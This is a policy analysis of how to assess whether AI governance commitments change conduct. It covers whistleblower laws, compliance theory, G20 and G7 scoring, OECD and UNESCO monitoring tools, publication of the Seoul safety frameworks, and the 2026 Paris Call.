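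California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar rules in SB 315. These provisions don't protect someone who takes the same information to a journalist, as the sources for the Axios story did.

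They might not have helped the Superalignment team either. OpenAI promised the computing power in an announcement, not in a safety framework, so an employee who reported the shortfall under a law like SB 53 would probably have had to argue that the shortfall created a specific and substantial danger. Company policies can go further. The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for protecting employees who report a breach of a public safety commitment, but gave none of them any points for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

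## Testing whether international principles change conduct

Staff can tell an assessor why their company delayed a launch, but it is much harder to find out why dozens of governments changed their AI policies after endorsing the same principles. A government that endorses the OECD's transparency principle and then makes its ministries explain their algorithms has implemented the principle. But it had no effect if the government acted because of a court case or a scandal at home and would have made the same rule without the principle.

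### The missing comparison

The effect of a principle is the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done without the principle. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so assessors have to estimate it from the signatory's conduct at other times or from the conduct of other bodies.

A before-and-after comparison can rule out a promise as the original cause of a practice by showing that the practice came first. But it can't separate the promise's effect from the effects of other events in the same years. Governments adopted the OECD principles in May 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a political priority nearly everywhere. Almost any count of AI policies would have risen over that period even without the principles.

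Comparing signatories with non-signatories removes the influence of events that affected both groups equally. But because signing is voluntary, the groups may have differed from the start. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored higher than later signatories, perhaps because they already did much of what the commitments required.

An assessor can reduce both problems by comparing the change among signatories with the change among non-signatories. If *S* is the share of signatories that follow a practice, *N* is the share of non-signatories that do, and 0 and 1 mark the dates before and after signing, then

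estimated effect = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀).

In an invented example, the share of governments with a public register of their AI systems rises from 20 to 50 per cent among signatories to a principle and from 10 to 30 per cent among non-signatories. Comparing signatories before and after signing gives an estimated effect of 30 percentage points, and comparing the two groups at the end gives 20. Subtracting the non-signatories' rise from the signatories' rise gives 10. This is the best of the three estimates if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the principle. An assessor can partly check this condition by seeing whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before signing.

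Even this method is hard to apply to the OECD principles, because the non-signatories are not a clean comparison group. China and India do not adhere to the OECD text, but in June 2019 they endorsed principles drawn from it as members of the G20, a group of large economies.

Borrowed wording is easier to trace than changes in conduct. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's revised 2023 definition, so the OECD almost certainly influenced that part of the law. An assessor would still have to find out whether the definition has changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

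### What high compliance is worth

Scholars of international law have argued for decades about what it means when states keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes (*On compliance*, 1993) argue that states often miss their obligations without having decided that cheating would benefit them. They also think that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, so "states usually comply" is a working assumption rather than a finding. They attribute failures mainly to ambiguous texts, governments' lack of capacity to act, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. They propose clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

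Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that it shows much about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in her own district and another. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which agreements to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

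Downs and colleagues would therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. Judging depth, like judging results, requires an estimate of what states would have done without the agreement. They suggest basing this estimate on conditions when the agreement was signed or on the trend beforehand, and admit that both methods are crude.

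They also argue that deeper agreements need more enforcement. In a simple repeated game, a party gains *G* by cheating once and then loses *L* in each of the *T* periods for which the others punish it. If it values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

*G* ≤ *L* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

With *δ* = 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, two periods of punishment amount to about 1.9 times *L*, and permanent punishment amounts to 19 times *L*. In their example, both sides would set tariffs at 100 per cent without a treaty. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If nobody punishes cheating, the right-hand side is zero, and only promises that nobody gains by breaking will last.

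Their argument concerns agreements to cut back something each party would like to keep, such as tariffs or arms. Most AI principles are not like that, because a government gives up very little by publishing guidance on transparency. The argument does apply to the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high, and to Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause alone. Clearer wording or technical help would not have removed the pressure from competitors.

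Chayes and Chayes explain some other cases better. OpenAI and its critics could not agree on what its clause about misalignment safeguards required, and North Macedonia's auditors found that the public sector was not prepared to use AI. An assessor who finds a breach can ask whether a clearer text or more staff would have prevented it. If the body would still have gained by breaking the promise, Downs and colleagues probably explain the breach better.

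### Scoring a G20 pledge

The Toronto researchers who score the G7 also score the G20, on the same scale from −1 to +1. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, convert an average score *S* into a percentage *P* with the formula

*P* = 50 × (*S* + 1).

They add that a −1 does not necessarily mean a government was unwilling to comply, since some policies take several years, which is consistent with Chayes and Chayes's view of compliance.

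At New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, split this promise into two parts, cooperation and discussions. A member that promoted both scores +1, one that promoted only cooperation scores 0, and one that promoted neither scores −1.

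Argentina's score shows how the method works. In September 2023 Argentina helped to organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI, with Colombian officials on the panel, which counts as cooperation. In October it held a regional conference that covered rules for AI in South America, which counts as discussing governance. Argentina therefore scores +1, or 100 per cent, for two events held within about five weeks of the summit. Raina and Batra also credit it with joining a group of countries that support the G7's voluntary AI code, so endorsing one non-binding text counts towards carrying out another.

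All 20 members scored +1. The evidence for Argentina also includes a March 2024 United Nations resolution that calls for cooperation on AI and recommends compatible standards. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus, so countries outside the G20 supported it too. If that support is enough for both parts of the pledge, as the scoring rules seem to allow, countries that never made the pledge would also score close to 100 per cent, and the pledge's estimated effect would be close to zero. Downs and colleagues compare this kind of pledge to an easy piece of music.

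Two years earlier, at Rome, the leaders had promised to advance the implementation of the G20's AI principles while considering the needs of small firms. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) set a much stricter test. Full compliance required strong action in five areas: research, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. Some of that action also had to help small firms or start-ups. Money, laws or new institutions counted as strong action, but declarations and talks did not. Ten members scored +1, nine scored 0 and South Africa scored −1, which gives an average of 0.45, or 73 per cent.

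The leaders promised less in 2023 and the test was easier, so the rise from 73 to 100 per cent does not show that the G20 became more serious about AI. The stricter test also appears to count spending from before the promise. Dawe and colleagues' evidence for Argentina includes more than 12 billion pesos that a ministry allocated to technology businesses and projects during 2021. The summit took place on the last two days of October, so the ministry had probably allocated most of that money by then.

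These percentages, like the G7's, are higher than the rate of full compliance because partial compliance earns half marks. Scott, in *G7 France*, puts the G7's average on 22 digital and AI commitments at 74 per cent. A group would get that average if 48 per cent of its scores were for full compliance and the rest were for partial compliance. Rapson and Kirton (2024) report that members have fully met only 62 per cent of G7 commitments and 54 per cent of G20 ones.

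The choice of commitments also matters. Wu and Kaur assessed 13 of the 174 commitments that leaders made at Rio in 2024, and none of the 13 was about AI. One criterion for selection was that members could comply to some degree within a year. This is practical for an annual report, but it favours commitments that are fairly easy to start on.

### Who fills in the forms

International bodies have also built monitoring tools. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, has a readiness assessment to accompany its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The G7 has a reporting framework for the code of conduct it agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima Process, its initiative on advanced AI. The OECD has its periodic reports and the AI Policy Toolkit, whose questionnaire it issued as a worksheet (OECD, 2026).

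| Tool | Who fills it in | Who checks it | What is published | How many took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reports on its AI Principles | National officials, who enter their policies in a database | OECD staff, then the committee of member states | The database and the reports | About 70 jurisdictions, with more than 900 policies, by 2023 |
| OECD AI Policy Toolkit | Each country, assessing itself | The worksheet names no reviewer | The full list of questions | The worksheet gives no number |
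| UNESCO readiness assessment | An expert working with a national team | UNESCO staff and the national team | A country report with recommendations | About 70 countries had started or finished by 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework | AI developers and other organisations | Nobody verifies the answers | Each organisation's answers, on an OECD website | 20 organisations in the first round, in 2025 |

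The OECD collects policies from national officials for its reports, sorts them under the principle or recommendation they seem to serve, and describes what governments are doing. This is a good way to find out which policies exist. However, a policy can fit a principle without having been influenced by it, and officials have little reason to submit policies that failed.

The toolkit is simpler. A government answers 85 questions in six areas, from governance to education, by ticking one of four boxes: "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes / Implemented". The worksheet has no space for evidence. It also combines "No" and "Don't know" in one box, so a country that has no way to report AI incidents gives the same answer as a country whose official does not know whether it has one.

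Adding up a country's ticks would give a misleading total. The questionnaire covers subsidised computing for AI research twice, under research and again under computing. "Yes" is a good sign on almost every question, but one question is whether laws restrict access to cloud computing. A country can also tick "Yes / Implemented" because it has signed a non-binding declaration. Some questions are much more closely tied to practice, such as whether ministries can routinely share data without significant legal or technical barriers. An assessor could start with those and ask for an example.

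UNESCO's assessment relies less on self-reporting because an outside expert does much of the work. The expert and the national team gather information on a country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and infrastructure, then recommend what to do next. The result is mostly a diagnosis, and it becomes evidence of change only if someone repeats the assessment. Even then, there are hardly any countries outside the agreement to compare with, because all 193 member states adopted UNESCO's recommendation. An assessor could instead compare countries assessed early with those assessed later, though the early ones may have been keener to begin with.

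Under the Hiroshima framework, companies answer questions on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same question and, after a second round, see how each company's answers have changed. But a company that has tested its models with simulated attacks since 2021 can give the same answer as one that started because of the Hiroshima code of conduct. Also asking when each practice began and what prompted it would make the answers much more useful for judging whether the code changed companies' conduct.

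### What the Seoul deadline produced

The Seoul commitments are easier to test because they require a specific document by a set date. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Nine of them (56 per cent) had published finished frameworks by the deadline, the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft, which it replaced in August 2025. Counting that draft raises the share to 63 per cent.

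Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, according to MLex (2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has listed the larger group since then, so any percentage should be reported with the list it is based on. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, the ten above plus those of Magic and Nvidia, which is 60 per cent of the 20 signatories. The other eight signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Mistral and Zhipu apparently still had no published framework in mid-2026.

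The companies had promised more than publication, and the Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. This is compatible with the count above, since a company can publish a framework on time but leave out something it promised to include. Most of the frameworks also scored poorly for quality.

To estimate what the Seoul summit changed, an assessor has to exclude frameworks published before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Magic published one months before it signed. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit, perhaps because it knew what it was about to promise. Seven of the original sixteen signatories published after signing. Naver published in mid-2024, and the other six published in early February 2025, just before or at the deadline.

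Those six dates are hard to explain without the Seoul summit. The promise very probably determined when the companies published, and it may have determined whether some of them published at all. However, the EU's code of practice followed in July 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and both require frameworks from the companies they cover. Some of the six would probably have published within a year anyway, and for them the promise may have brought publication forward by several months.

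The comparison with non-signatories supports the same conclusion. Every framework METR counted came from a signatory, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had none. But companies already willing to write a framework were also more likely to sign, so the gap between signatories (60 per cent) and non-signatories (zero) is almost certainly larger than the effect of signing.

Neither side of the treaty debate fully explains why eight companies did not publish. The duty to publish was clear, so ambiguity is a weak explanation. Lack of capacity is not much better, since Magic, a small start-up, published and Samsung did not. Inflection is the best case for Chayes and Chayes, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff two months before the Seoul summit. Downs and colleagues would expect most companies to keep a promise that demanded so little, and most did. But with no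 penalty for missing the deadline, even a small burden may have deterred the others.

### A pledge without a deadline

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026) gives an assessor much less to check because it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

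Sources differ on who signed the call, so the list of signatories needs checking. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four non-profit or research organisations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, which may explain the difference, but attending does not commit a government to the text. The list also needs a date, because the call remains open to new signatories. One of the four organisations is SaferAI, whose researchers scored the companies' safety frameworks. If it also assessed whether signatories follow the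 call, it would be assessing a text it had signed.

The pledges in the table come from ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which describes the call in detail.

| Pledge | What an assessor could check | What makes it hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository | Whether the repository exists and what each signatory has put in it | No date, no named body to build it, and room to argue over what is sensitive |
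| Developers report their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | System cards | OpenAI and Anthropic already did this |
| Developers make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate models | Who had access, to which models, and when | No minimum access or number of models |
| Developers set up ways to interrupt their systems | A demonstration, with records of past use | No required speed, and outsiders can't see the mechanism |
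| Governments provide safe channels for whistleblowers | Whether a channel is open and protects its users | No date, and existing channels might count |
| Signatories consider a new mechanism for cooperation | Minutes of one meeting | Considering it is enough |

A signatory could meet the second pledge without doing anything new, and it could answer any complaint about the first by saying the work is not finished. On the G20 scale, a signatory that had attended a planning meeting for the repository might well score 0, meaning work in progress, which a table would show as 50 per cent. Without common risk limits, two developers could test the same danger, reach opposite conclusions from similar results, and both keep their promise.

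Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents of the call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Downs and colleagues would expect the same of any pledge that a company could profit from breaking. The repository is more likely to work, because publishing results that a company already has and does not consider sensitive takes little effort, and an empty entry beside a competitor's full one would be embarrassing.

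An assessor can replace the missing deadline with a chosen date, such as 9 November 2027, and label it as the assessor's own. Recording now what signatories and comparable non-signatories do would be even more useful. Google, Meta, the United States and China have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. If Google and Meta open their models to outside testers as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic do over the next year, the Paris Call will be a poor explanation for the change.
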